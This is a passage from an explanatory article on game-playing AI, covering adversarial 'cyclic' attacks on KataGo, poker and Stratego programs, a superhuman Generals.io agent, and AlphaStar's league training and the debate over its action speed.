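For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the attacker until KataGo stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo, and repeated this nine times. With a modest amount of search, KataGo won more than 95% of games against each attacker it had trained against. But the last attacker still beat the final KataGo in 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. To a human, the new rings looked much like the old ones and were no harder to defend against. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, which limits how many rounds are practical.

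The team also tried a different type of network. KataGo's networks were convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points. Wu had proposed that this encourages a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. The team therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it reaches top human level at 32,768 simulations. A retrained cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of games even when it used twice that many simulations. The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 simulations. KataGo added support for transformer networks in 2026, but these results give little reason to expect that the change will remove the weakness.

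Deeper search helps. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on ten positions from games it had lost, each taken from the last moment when it could still have won. It played a losing move in all ten at 1,600 simulations and a winning move in eight at 500,000. But attackers that trained against deeper search set longer traps, with the decisive mistake coming 8.4 moves before the capture on average, up from 6.4. The team also gave KataGo a billion simulations in each of five positions that it had lost at a million, and it chose a losing move every time.

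Search has trouble here because it relies on the network's judgement, as it did with Lee Sedol's move 78. If the network rates the ring as safe until just before the capture, the search has to read almost that far ahead to find the danger.

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's training has continued since then, so attacking today's version may be harder.

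### A missing concept or an unavoidable weakness?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, a feature that amateurs learn easily. A more general explanation is that Go is too complex for perfect play, so every program has some weakness, and an opponent that trains only against that program may eventually find it.

The ring experiments favour the missing-concept explanation over general weakness. General weakness would not explain why changing a single stone upsets KataGo's evaluation, or why a trick learned against KataGo works on Leela Zero and FineArt. The new attacker in the table also supports the missing-concept explanation. Tseng and colleagues started its training from an early version that did not use rings and kept it away from the earlier rounds of the arms race, but it still ended up using a ring.

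The passing and gift attacks support the general explanation, since neither needs a ring. The passing attacker was also closely fitted to one network. It won nearly every game against the 2022 KataGo without search, but only about 22% against an older, weaker version.

On its own, though, the general explanation implies only that a winning opponent exists, not that the opponent will be a novice-level player or that a person will be able to copy it. Unlike a fixed program, people can also learn from a defeat. An amateur who loses a ring of stones once will probably watch for the next one, while the 2022 version of KataGo repeated the mistake in hundreds of games.

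A third possibility is that the programs don't see far enough ahead. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's version of *Beyond the Board* suggested that the newer attacks delay the collapse until it is too far ahead for the network to detect. This fits the longer traps that attackers set against deeper search. It doesn't explain the paired positions, where breaking the ring changed KataGo's evaluation even though the best moves stayed the same.

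Researchers could test whether the missing concept is the main problem by supplying it by hand. KataGo's network already receives a hand-written marker on stones that a player can capture in a ladder, a zigzag chase across the board. Researchers could add a similar marker for ring-shaped groups in danger and then train new attackers against the resulting program. If the concept is the main problem, attackers should need far more computing power to beat the new program. If they found other tricks with about as much computing power as before, the general explanation would be more plausible. Testing the new tricks on other programs would also help, because a trick that beats only one network probably exploits a quirk of that network.

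Researchers could also change how the programs learn. Because the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only against itself. Training against a varied pool of opponents might expose a program to rings early. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained in such a pool, but human players still found ways to exploit it, as they did with OpenAI's Dota 2 program.

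Existing results suggest that the missing concept causes most of KataGo's losses to these attackers. Because of the gift attack, teaching KataGo the concept would probably not be enough to make it safe from them.

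## Does hidden information stop AI?

AlphaGo's search starts from a position that both players can see, but a poker player can't see the opponent's cards. A program could list some likely versions of the hidden facts, search each one as if it were a Go position, and play the move that does best on average. But this method doesn't account for how often the player makes a move, which also affects the move's value when information is hidden. A bluff, for example, works only if the opponent doesn't expect one.

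### Why Go's look-ahead fails

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) demonstrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors. The winner takes one point from the loser, or two points if either player chose scissors. Player 1 chooses first but hides the choice until Player 2 has chosen, so Player 2 gains nothing by going second.

Suppose Player 1 plays rock with probability r, paper with probability p and scissors with probability s. Player 2's average score per round is then

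replying with rock: 2s − p

replying with paper: r − 2s

replying with scissors: 2p − 2r

Rock, for example, wins two points against scissors and loses one against paper. If Player 2 knows how often Player 1 plays each move, Player 2 will pick the reply that scores highest on average, so Player 1 wants that score to be as low as possible. If any of the three replies' average scores differs from zero, at least one is positive, so Player 1 does best by making all three zero. That means playing rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. The game is symmetric, so the same mix is best for Player 2.

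Game theorists call this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing strategy while the other keeps theirs.

If Player 1 is a program that looks ahead as AlphaGo does, it considers the three positions that can follow its first move and estimates what each is worth if both sides play their best from there. Player 2's best play is the 40-40-20 mix. Against it, rock loses one point 40% of the time and wins two points 20% of the time, for an average of zero. Paper and scissors also average zero, so playing rock every time appears to be as good as mixing moves. But an opponent who notices will play paper and win a point every round. The search goes wrong because it treats Player 2's mix as fixed, when Player 2 would change it in response.

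A strategy's exploitability is how much it loses by being predictable. For KataGo, this was a win rate above 50% for its opponent. In this game, it is the average number of points per round that the best possible opponent wins.

| Player 1's strategy | Player 2's best reply | Exploitability (points per round) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% rock, 40% paper, 20% scissors | All replies score zero | 0 |
| One third each | Rock | 0.33 |
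| Half rock, half paper | Paper | 0.5 |
| Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Always scissors | Rock | 2 |

An equilibrium strategy protects a player but doesn't necessarily exploit the opponent's mistakes. Against someone who always plays rock, the 40-40-20 mix still averages zero, while playing paper every time would win a point a round. In larger games the difference matters less, because opponents also make errors, such as folding a winning hand, that hurt them against any sensible strategy.

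Go has equilibria too, but a Go player can reach one without randomizing moves, because a winning move still wins if the opponent predicts it. KataGo lost to the cyclic attack because it misjudged positions, whereas a poker program can judge every hand correctly and still lose because its play is predictable.

### Poker

AI researchers' main test for hidden information was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player holds two private cards and can bet any amount. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* puts the number of decision points at 10¹⁶¹, far too many for a program to work through even once. Their program, Libratus, dealt with this in three steps.

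Libratus first solved a simplified game. It treated a bet of $101 like a bet of $100, and grouped similar hands in the last two of the four betting rounds. It then played this smaller game against itself, keeping a running total of "regret" for each action, meaning how much better that action would have done than what the program actually did. It chose an action more often as its regret grew. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that keeps losing to paper builds up regret for scissors and starts playing it more. Its choices swing back and forth, but their average over many rounds settles towards the equilibrium.

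During play, Libratus worked out a more detailed strategy for the rest of a hand once it reached the third betting round, or earlier if few possibilities remained. To avoid the rock-paper-scissors trap, it let its simulated opponent choose, for any cards the opponent might hold, between playing on against the new strategy and taking the amount those cards would have earned against the old one. This ensured that the new strategy was at most slightly worse than the old one, whichever cards the opponent had. Libratus also used its human opponents' actual bets to decide which gaps in its simplified game to fill in.

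In January 2017 the poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four top professionals, who competed for shares of a $200,000 prize pool. It beat each of them. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm built the program, it won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.

Poker usually has more than two players, and the theory is weaker for such games. With two players whose interests are directly opposed, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average if the players take turns in each seat. With three or more, it can lose, because the others' choices may happen to hurt the same player. Still, Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that their next program, Pluribus, was stronger than top professionals in the six-player game. According to Carnegie Mellon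 University, Pluribus played 10,000 hands in one test against 13 professionals, five at a time, who had each won more than $1 million at poker.

Pluribus handled look-ahead with the method from the 2018 paper. Where its search stops, it lets each player choose among several strategies for the rest of the game instead of assigning the position a single value. A predictable plan then scores badly because one of the opponents' strategies will exploit it. The method needs little computing power. An earlier two-player program used it to defeat two leading poker programs with a four-core processor and 16 gigabytes of memory.

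Another remedy changes what counts as a position. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) imagine a game in which two players each get one of 52 cards but only a referee sees them. On each turn, a player announces how often they would fold, call or raise with every possible card, and the referee acts for them according to the card they hold. The players then update their estimates of who holds what. Since neither player has private information, a position consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might have, and it has a single value under best play. The paper's program, ReBeL, trained on such positions with self-play and search, much as AlphaZero did on Go boards, and beat a top professional at two-player hold'em.

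The list of probabilities has to cover every possible hidden hand. Two-player hold'em has only 1,326 of them, but many games hide far more.

### Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board. The pieces have different ranks, and the opponent sees only their backs. Players take turns moving one piece, and when two pieces meet, both players learn what they are and the lower rank usually leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so a program can't keep a probability for each one.

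DeepMind (2022) concluded that tree search could not handle a game as large as Stratego. Its program, DeepNash, learned through self-play to choose moves without looking ahead. It reached the all-time top three on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform, but was still not better than the best humans.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature in 2026) describes Ataraxos, a program that surpassed the best human players. It began with random play and learned only from games against itself. When information is hidden, self-play tends to cycle between strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays too much rock will learn to play paper against its copy, then scissors, then rock again. The team damped these cycles by rewarding the program for varying its moves. The reward was strong early in training,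 when the program changed quickly, and weaker later, when it made smaller adjustments. Reducing the reward too fast made the program predictable and often easy to exploit, while reducing it too slowly kept its skill from fully developing.

Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos also looks ahead. A second network, trained on finished self-play games where the hidden pieces are known, predicts the opponent's pieces from what the player has seen. Before each move, the program uses this network to generate plausible versions of the opponent's army. It plays out each candidate move against them, up to 40 moves deep, and averages the estimated results. It then shifts its existing move probabilities a limited amount towards the moves that did well, as a training step would, and picks a move at random using the new probabilities. Always choosing the move with the highest average could make it predictable.

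The team tested Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. They played 20 games over three weeks, and Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he had time to look for weaknesses. He earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of his fee. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. It also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

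The margin over Niemeijer was unprecedented in top-level Stratego, where players have to gamble and the best lose to weaker opponents more often than in chess. But a person has little chance of finding a rare flaw in 20 games, whereas the KataGo attacker used a huge number of games in training. The match is therefore better evidence of average strength than of worst-case strength.

Thinking time may have helped Ataraxos a little. Each player had 15 minutes plus three extra seconds per move, or an average of six seconds a move over 300 moves. Ataraxos averaged 1.26 seconds, so it was never short of time. Moving a Stratego piece takes no dexterity, though, and the program needed no more time for a difficult position than for an easy one.

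Training used 16 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, for one week, plus four more for four days to train the network that predicts hidden pieces. The whole system cost a few thousand dollars. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the main training run used about 1/500 of the computing power and 1/30 of the self-play games that DeepNash did. The improvement therefore came from a better method as well as a faster simulator.

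The same approach also won four 50-game series against top players of Barrage, a quicker version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. It set records among programs in Hanabi, where teammates cooperate but can't see their own cards, and in *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. In a separate project, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) built Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, which hides the parts of the board that a player's pieces can't reach.

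All of these games have turns, so a player can stop and think about what the opponent might be hiding, and nothing changes in the meantime.

### Generals.io

Generals.io is a browser game that combines hidden information with real-time play. Two players start on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, each with one base, called a general. The general produces one soldier every other turn, as does every castle that a player captures. Every 50 turns, each cell a player owns also produces one. Players move soldiers between neighbouring cells, and when opposing armies meet, their soldiers cancel out one for one. A player wins by capturing the enemy general.

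Players see only the cells they own and adjacent cells. A scoreboard shows how much land and how many soldiers the opponent has in total, but not where they are. A player who watches these totals can work out whether the opponent is expanding or saving up for an attack. Players also need to plan far ahead, because taking a castle uses up at least 40 soldiers and leaves the player weak for a while, but helps for the rest of the game.

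The game advances in half-second ticks. On each tick, each player makes one move or passes, without seeing the other's choice. This limits each player to 120 moves a minute, well below the 165 to 205 effective actions a minute that good StarCraft II players average.

Matej Straka built his first Generals.io agent for his master's thesis and describes it in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026). The agent learned to imitate strong players from 16,320 recorded games, then improved through self-play. But it became stuck in one style, gathering an army and attacking, which players who knew how to defend could beat. Straka added rewards for gaining land and soldiers and trained the agent against several earlier versions of itself, which lifted it into the top 25. It still won only about 10% of its games against the best humans.

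*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a second agent that used none of this. It started from random play, learned without human games, and always played against the current version of itself. Its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. DeepMind, by contrast, had trained its StarCraft program against a league of specialised opponents.

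The team still gave the agent some help. On a full-sized map, an untrained agent almost never finds the enemy general, so it almost never receives a reward. Early games therefore started with the two generals only two to six cells apart, and the distance grew over five stages to at least 17. The team also gave the network a memory of facts such as where it had last seen enemy soldiers.

Most of the gain over the thesis agent came from more practice. The new simulator runs more than 40 million game turns a second on one graphics chip, while the older one ran about 3,500 on ordinary processors. The agent trained for seven days on four chips, and with that many games it needed no reward beyond the game's result. Extra rewards for land and soldiers still speed up learning. In a smaller experiment, agents with them led by about 150 Elo points after one day and 90 after two.

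Two changes that needed little extra computation also helped. The agent trained only on the quarter of its moves whose consequences differed most from what it expected, which halved the time for each round of training. In matches, it used its network's settings averaged over roughly the last thousand rounds. The team suspects that averaging preserves skills against older styles of play that the newest version no longer faces.

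Simple self-play was unfashionable because researchers had long assumed that methods based on game theory would beat general-purpose ones when information was hidden, as MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* explains. The general-purpose methods, called policy gradients, make successful moves more likely, as AlphaGo's self-play stage did. A study of more than 7,000 training runs found that the specialised methods did not outperform them. Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent are larger examples of the same finding.

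The Generals.io agent plays directly from its network, without looking ahead, so it has to infer what the fog hides from the current board, its memory and the scoreboard. Part of its network appears to track the enemy general. The team divided the map into 64 blocks and checked which block this part weighted most heavily on turns after the armies had met but before the agent had seen the general. The general was in that block on 32% of turns, and in that block or one next to it on 79%. Random guessing would give 1.6% and 12%. The team did not establish that the agent's moves depend on this signal.

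From 8 April to 8 June 2026, the agent played on the game's public one-on-one ladder, under two account names and without further training. It finished first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. The table gives its record against human opponents. The figures for the two strongest, Mithraaaa and shimatetsu, cover games up to 20 September and overlap with the other rows.

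| Human opponents | Games | Agent's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated below 80 | 346 | 306 | 88% |
| Rated 80 to 89 | 235 | 198 | 84% |
| Rated 90 to 99 | 330 | 263 | 80% |
| Rated 100 or more | 158 | 110 | 70% |
| Mithraaaa | 256 | 189 | 74% |
| shimatetsu | 50 | 32 | 64% |

The 189–67 record against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, is strong evidence. The 32–18 record against shimatetsu is weaker, since an equal player would do that well about 3% of the time. Both players knew that their opponent was a bot and could look for ways to exploit it. Straka and colleagues also recalculated everyone's ratings from all 173,776 ranked games of those two months. The agent ranked first under every method they tried, with a lead of 137 to 156 Elo points in the Elo versions. The version that gives the most weight to recent games left a 25% chance that someone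 else was at least as good.

Straka's team released the simulator and training code, and others built on them. By the time he wrote his account, the agent had dropped to second place on the ladder.

### How much did speed matter in Generals.io?

Hidden information and long plans don't stop AI in games that demand little hand speed. This holds in turn-based games and in Generals.io, which is played in real time but is still some way from StarCraft or League of Legends.

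The agent had no artificial reaction delay. According to the paper's supplement, it ran on a laptop without a graphics chip, connected through the game's interface for bots, and typically took 32 milliseconds to choose a move. It could therefore respond on every half-second tick to what it had just seen, and it never pressed a wrong key. A person's reaction time uses up much of that half second, so anyone who hesitates may lose a turn.

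The cap of one move per tick limits this advantage, since the agent can't make ten moves while a person makes one. But precise movement matters in close fights in Generals.io, and a player who wastes no ticks benefits in every one. The creator of the strongest hand-written bot for the game called the agent's "ability to flow army in complex situations" phenomenal. Moving an army well takes both planning and exact control, so we can't tell from this praise which one gave the agent its advantage.

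The lead over the best human is also fairly small. A 74% win rate corresponds to about 180 Elo points, much less than the lead of the best Go programs over the top professionals. Some of the difference arises because a player who can't see the enemy base sometimes has to guess. Even so, a modest handicap could remove a lead of that size.

The human competition was also limited. The ladder had 14,616 active players during those two months, and only 571 played at least 100 ranked games. StarCraft II and League of Legends have full-time professionals, so the best Generals.io players may be further from the limit of human skill than the best players of those games.

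The agent has played only one-against-one games, although Generals.io has team and free-for-all modes and the simulator supports both. Its choices are also simpler than those in the larger games. It controls one kind of soldier and has at most 4,761 combinations of cell and action per turn, compared with about 10²⁶ choices in StarCraft II.

Researchers could measure how much of the agent's success comes from its reactions by showing it the board one tick late, making it miss an occasional turn, and having it play the same opponents again. If it still won about three quarters of its games against Mithraaaa, better decisions would be the more likely explanation for its lead.

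## How did AlphaStar learn StarCraft II?

The Generals.io agent learned without human games. When DeepMind tried the same approach with AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar was weaker than the "very easy" opponent that comes with the game. The version that outranked 99.8% of human players in 2019 began by copying human play. It then trained against a league of other programs, some of which existed only to find its weaknesses.

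### What AlphaStar sees and does

Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar receives an overview map and a list of the units it can see, with their properties, rather than screen images. The fog of war hides enemy units from the list just as it hides them from a person. AlphaStar also has a movable camera, and the list gives only the owner, type and position of enemy units outside the camera's view. For all other units, the list includes details that a human player has to remember or work out, such as how soon an enemy unit can fire again.

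For each action, AlphaStar chooses what to do, which units should do it, what to target, and when to look at the game again. It might choose "attack" from several hundred types of action, then eight of its units, then one enemy as the target, and then a wait of ten game steps, a little under half a second. Each choice depends on the ones before it. A player with 50 units can pick 2⁵⁰ different groups of them, or about 10¹⁵.

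AlphaStar plays directly from its policy network, which keeps a memory of the game so far. Unlike AlphaGo, it doesn't use tree search, which needs a model that predicts how the game will continue. The models that researchers have built for StarCraft are imperfect.

### Copying people, then improving on them

DeepMind trained the network to predict each player's next action, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. People follow many different plans, and a network that learned a blend of them might play none of them well. The team therefore gave the network a summary of the player's strategy for each game, called z. It contains the first 20 buildings and units the player made, in order, and everything the player had at any point in the game. The team left the summary blank 10% of the time, so the network also learned to play without one.

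After further training on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, the imitation network already played better than 84% of ranked humans.

The network then improved by playing full games against other programs, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A value network helped identify which stretches of play had gone better than expected. During training, the value network could see both players' units, which AlphaStar itself never could. In one test, agents won 82% of their games when trained with this extra information and 22% without it.

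A reward for winning does little to help a program discover new strategies. An agent that has become good at fighting with ground units will lose at first if it tries aircraft, because aircraft require a particular series of buildings and different skills in battle. Training would then discourage the agent from using aircraft long before it learned to win with them.

DeepMind used human games to preserve such strategies. The agent started as a copy of the imitation network and was penalized whenever its action probabilities moved away from that network's. In some games it also received a summary z of a human game and earned a reward for following it. The reward depended partly on the number of changes needed to turn the agent's build order into the human's. If the human built a Gateway, an Assimilator and a second Gateway, and the agent left out the Assimilator, that counted as one change.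 In its games against people, AlphaStar had no summary to follow and chose its own strategy.

The team measured how much each use of human games contributed to AlphaStar's strength. The ratings below come from a simplified test with one race on one map. A program that never acts has a rating of zero.

| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| The game's "very easy" opponent | 418 |
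| The game's "elite" opponent | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the reward for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Training AlphaStar to win after it had learned to imitate human games raised its rating by only 84 points over imitation alone. Adding a penalty for straying from human play raised it another 380, so human games helped most by guiding the agent throughout its training.

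These agents trained for 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of the full run, so the test doesn't prove that learning StarCraft requires human games. More practice might have helped, as it did with the Generals.io agent. But StarCraft offers far more choices than Generals.io, and DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an October post about the final version, says a program has almost no chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge.

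### Why self-play can go in circles

Human games gave AlphaStar a range of strategies, but plain self-play could still make it forget them. The October post illustrates the problem with three units of the Protoss, one of StarCraft's three races. Immortals are heavy ground units that do well against Stalkers, Void Rays are aircraft that Immortals can't shoot, and Stalkers can shoot aircraft. Suppose an army of each type beats its favoured opponent 80% of the time, and an agent learns only by playing the latest version of itself.

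| Stage | Agent's army | Win rate against previous stage | Win rate against stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stalkers | – | – |
| 2 | Immortals | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | Void Rays | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | Stalkers | 80% | 50% |

The agent beats its predecessor at every stage, but by stage 4 it is back where it started. In DeepMind's tests, an agent trained by plain self-play had a respectable rating of 1,519, but its worst win rate against its own earlier versions averaged 46%. When agents also practised against past versions, their rating barely changed, at 1,540, but the worst win rate rose to 71%.

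A standard remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the agent against all its past versions equally often. In the example, if the pool has one army of each type, every choice wins 50% of the time on average, so the agent gains nothing by switching. But a real pool soon fills with old versions that the agent beats every time, and it learns little from playing them.

AlphaStar instead played most often against the opponents that gave it trouble. If w is the agent's win rate against one opponent, the chance of meeting that opponent is

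(1 − w)ᵖ / the sum of (1 − w)ᵖ over all opponents

where p controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. With p set to 2, an agent that plays Stalkers has weights of 0.25 for Stalkers, 0.04 for Void Rays and 0.64 for Immortals. It therefore plays 69% of these games against Immortals and only 4% against Void Rays. If it responds by switching to Void Rays, most of its games will be against Stalkers. To do well, it has to learn to handle all three.

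No single choice in rock-paper-scissors can beat all three options. But a StarCraft player can scout, see which army is coming and build the right counter, so a single agent can in principle beat three strategies that counter each other in the same way.

### League training

Playing against its own past versions helps an agent only if those versions use strategies that would beat it. League training, AlphaStar's form of self-play, adds programs trained to find such strategies. For each of the three races, DeepMind trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. All twelve started from networks trained to imitate human players. Each regularly added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which had almost 900 players after 44 days.

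The main agents were trained to beat all opponents. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents, 50% against opponents chosen from all past players with the formula above, and 15% against past main exploiters and old main agents they could no longer beat.

The main exploiters trained only against the three main agents. When an exploiter could beat all three in more than 70% of games, or had run out of time, it added a copy of itself to the league and started again from the imitation network. The league exploiters trained to find strategies that no player in the league could beat. They also restarted occasionally so that they would try different strategies.

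An exploiter doesn't need to be a good all-round player. DeepMind compares it to a friend who helps someone train for StarCraft by playing one particular strategy. The friend might lose to most people, but the person training learns how to deal with that strategy.

In DeepMind's tests, main agents that trained alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. A point counts for less in the paper's rating formula than in standard Elo, so the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about two games in three. The exploiters were specialists, and the researchers found around 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors loops involving at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

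### The matches against professionals

In December 2018 an early version of AlphaStar beat two Team Liquid professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. TLO normally played Zerg but had to play Protoss, another of the game's three races. MaNa was a Protoss specialist and among the ten strongest in the world, according to *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January post announcing the results. This version could play only Protoss against Protoss on one map, and it saw everything its units could see without moving a camera. DeepMind used a different agent from the league in each game, so neither player could learn one opponent's habits and exploit them in the next game.

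DeepMind presented the results on a livestream in January 2019. The games AlphaStar won were recordings, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*. MaNa then beat a new prototype in a live game, which Smithsonian Magazine says tens of thousands of fans watched. The prototype had to move the in-game camera and had trained for only seven days.

MaNa won by exploiting how AlphaStar defended. He repeatedly flew Immortals to its base in a transport aircraft and lifted them out when defenders arrived. AlphaStar kept bringing its main army home to defend, which delayed its attack and gave MaNa time to build a stronger army. DeepMind had rated this type of agent above 7,000 on its internal leaderboard, higher than either professional. Agents earned those ratings mostly in games against other agents, which may not have prepared the prototype for this kind of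 raid.

### AlphaStar on the public ladder

The final version could play all three races, used a camera view and had a stricter limit on its actions. In 2019 it played 30 games with each race, anonymously, on Battle.net's European server.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Ranked players below it | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 of 30 |
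| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 of 30 |

All three ratings are in Grandmaster, the top league. The imitation network had an average rating of 3,699, so league training took AlphaStar from the top 16% of players to roughly the top 0.15%.

The server used for the ladder test had about 90,000 ranked players, so roughly 60 were rated above the Protoss agent and more than 200 above the Zerg agent. The test was not a match against the world's best players. TLO, who had lost 5–0 to the early version while playing his weaker race, had a rating of about 6,334.

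The test also gave people little chance to look for weaknesses. AlphaStar's opponents had agreed to take part, but they didn't know when they were facing it. DeepMind ended an earlier round of testing, held after 27 days of training, once players had worked out which account was AlphaStar's. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings don't directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated games.

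AlphaStar's recorded games show at least one weakness, against the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player secretly builds defensive turrets next to the enemy's base in the opening minutes. The opponent can stop this early by scouting, but may lose the base if they find the turrets too late. Huang, Wu and colleagues found in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) that Grandmaster players had easily beaten AlphaStar this way, and that it rarely scouted effectively.

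DeepMind tested AlphaStar against 17 programs that each followed a hand-picked strategy, such as a cannon rush, and its results improved during training. Exploiters therefore made AlphaStar more robust, but they didn't prepare it for everything a person might try. KataGo has a similar problem, although it learned from self-play without exploiters.

MaNa said of the final version that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

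### Later StarCraft programs

AlphaStar trained on 3,072 of Google's TPU cores, and several teams have since tried to match it with much less hardware. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent reported in *TStarBot-X* that shrinking the league alone didn't work. When they copied AlphaStar's design but trained about 30 times more slowly, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the rest of the league showed little variety. They suspected that the agents were not exploring enough.

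The team then started some exploiters from networks that had imitated different types of human game, and used hand-written rules to teach the main agent basics such as which units counter which. The resulting Zerg program, which didn't have to move a camera, won all 24 games against two players from Master, the league below Grandmaster, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters.

A Beijing company, inspir.ai, built a program that plays Terran, the third race. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) reports that exploiters struggled to discover the reaper rush, an early raid that people often use. The team therefore started new exploiters from the current main agent and rewarded them for following a specific human strategy. The main agent then learned to defend against the raid, even when people used it.

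In a live event in June 2020, SCC beat two professional champions, TIME and TooDming, each by two games to none. Against TIME it built many Vikings, aircraft that can also land and fight on the ground, and kept them landed. Human players rarely do this, but some copied it afterwards. Both professionals were impressed by how SCC managed its economy and kept expanding, but thought its control of individual units could improve.

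SCC played without a camera, on one map and only against Terran. By the end of training it averaged around 400 actions a minute, with peaks just under 1,000. The SCC team considers this comparable to top human players, while Huang and colleagues say it is far above them. SCC also played only two games against each professional, too few to show much about how it would do once they had studied it.

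DI-star, an open-source program from the Chinese group OpenDILab, follows AlphaStar's approach and lets people play against a Zerg agent on their own computers.

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, tested their program, ROA-Star, more thoroughly against professionals. In their own copy of AlphaStar, the exploiters had gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. Most exploiters in ROA-Star instead work on a specific human strategy. Some start from the main agent and refine a strategy it already wins with, while others practise one it carries out badly.

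ROA-Star also has a network that predicts what the opponent is building behind the fog. During training, the agent earned a reward every 30 seconds if its scouting had made the predictions more accurate. After both systems had trained for ten days on the same hardware, ROA-Star's main agent won at least 44% of its games against every program in either league, while the copy of AlphaStar won only 1% against its toughest opponent.

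The team then invited four Protoss professionals. Three of them played 20 games each, in two sessions a week apart, and could watch recordings of their games and plan between matches. Two chose to be paid by result, earning three times as much for a win as for a loss. The fourth, herO, played two best-of-three matches.

| Professional | World rank among Protoss players | ROA-Star's record |
|---|---|---|
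| herO | 2 | 3 wins, 2 losses |
| Jieshi | 19 | 10 wins, 10 losses |
| Cyan | 25 | 12 wins, 8 losses |
| MacSed | 39 | 10 wins, 10 losses |

ROA-Star's win rate fell as the professionals learned how it played. It won 32 games and lost 28 against the three who played it 20 times each, and an evenly matched player would win at least 32 of 60 games about 35% of the time. These results put it level with top professionals, although Huang and colleagues call it superhuman.

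ROA-Star averaged fewer than 240 actions a minute, with peaks below 800, and had to wait about 130 milliseconds between actions. The paper describes no camera limit like the final AlphaStar's, and every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map. Of these programs, ROA-Star has come closest to beating top professionals under human-like limits, but none has clearly done so.

Some recent StarCraft research tackles smaller or different problems. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-Based Scripts*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained programs to win six small battles. They still describe the amount of computing AlphaStar's approach needs as a challenge. In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, Wu and Hu (2026) had language models choose the strategy while ordinary code carried it out.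 They tested only GPT-4o and earlier models, and only against the game's built-in opponents.

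## How much did AlphaStar owe to speed?

League training gave AlphaStar good plans, but a StarCraft player also has to carry them out. In January 2019, DeepMind broadcast the program's 5–0 wins over TLO and MaNa, and many viewers thought it had won through fast, precise clicking. DeepMind published figures that seemed to show otherwise.

According to DeepMind, AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute in the ten games, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It acted on average 350 milliseconds after observing the game. DeepMind also trained a version that had to move a camera, and rated it almost as strong. DeepMind concluded from these results that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, in its overall plans and in battle, rather than faster clicks or reactions.

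The comparison with TLO was unreliable because his rapid-fire keys had inflated his APM count, as DeepMind explained in a note added five days after the announcement. DeepMind also acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM were sometimes higher than either player's.

Critics focused on those bursts. One of them, Aleksi Pietikäinen, argued that AlphaStar had played with superhuman speed and precision, according to Boing Boing. He thought DeepMind had failed to hold the program to human limits and probably knew it.

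### Why averages mislead

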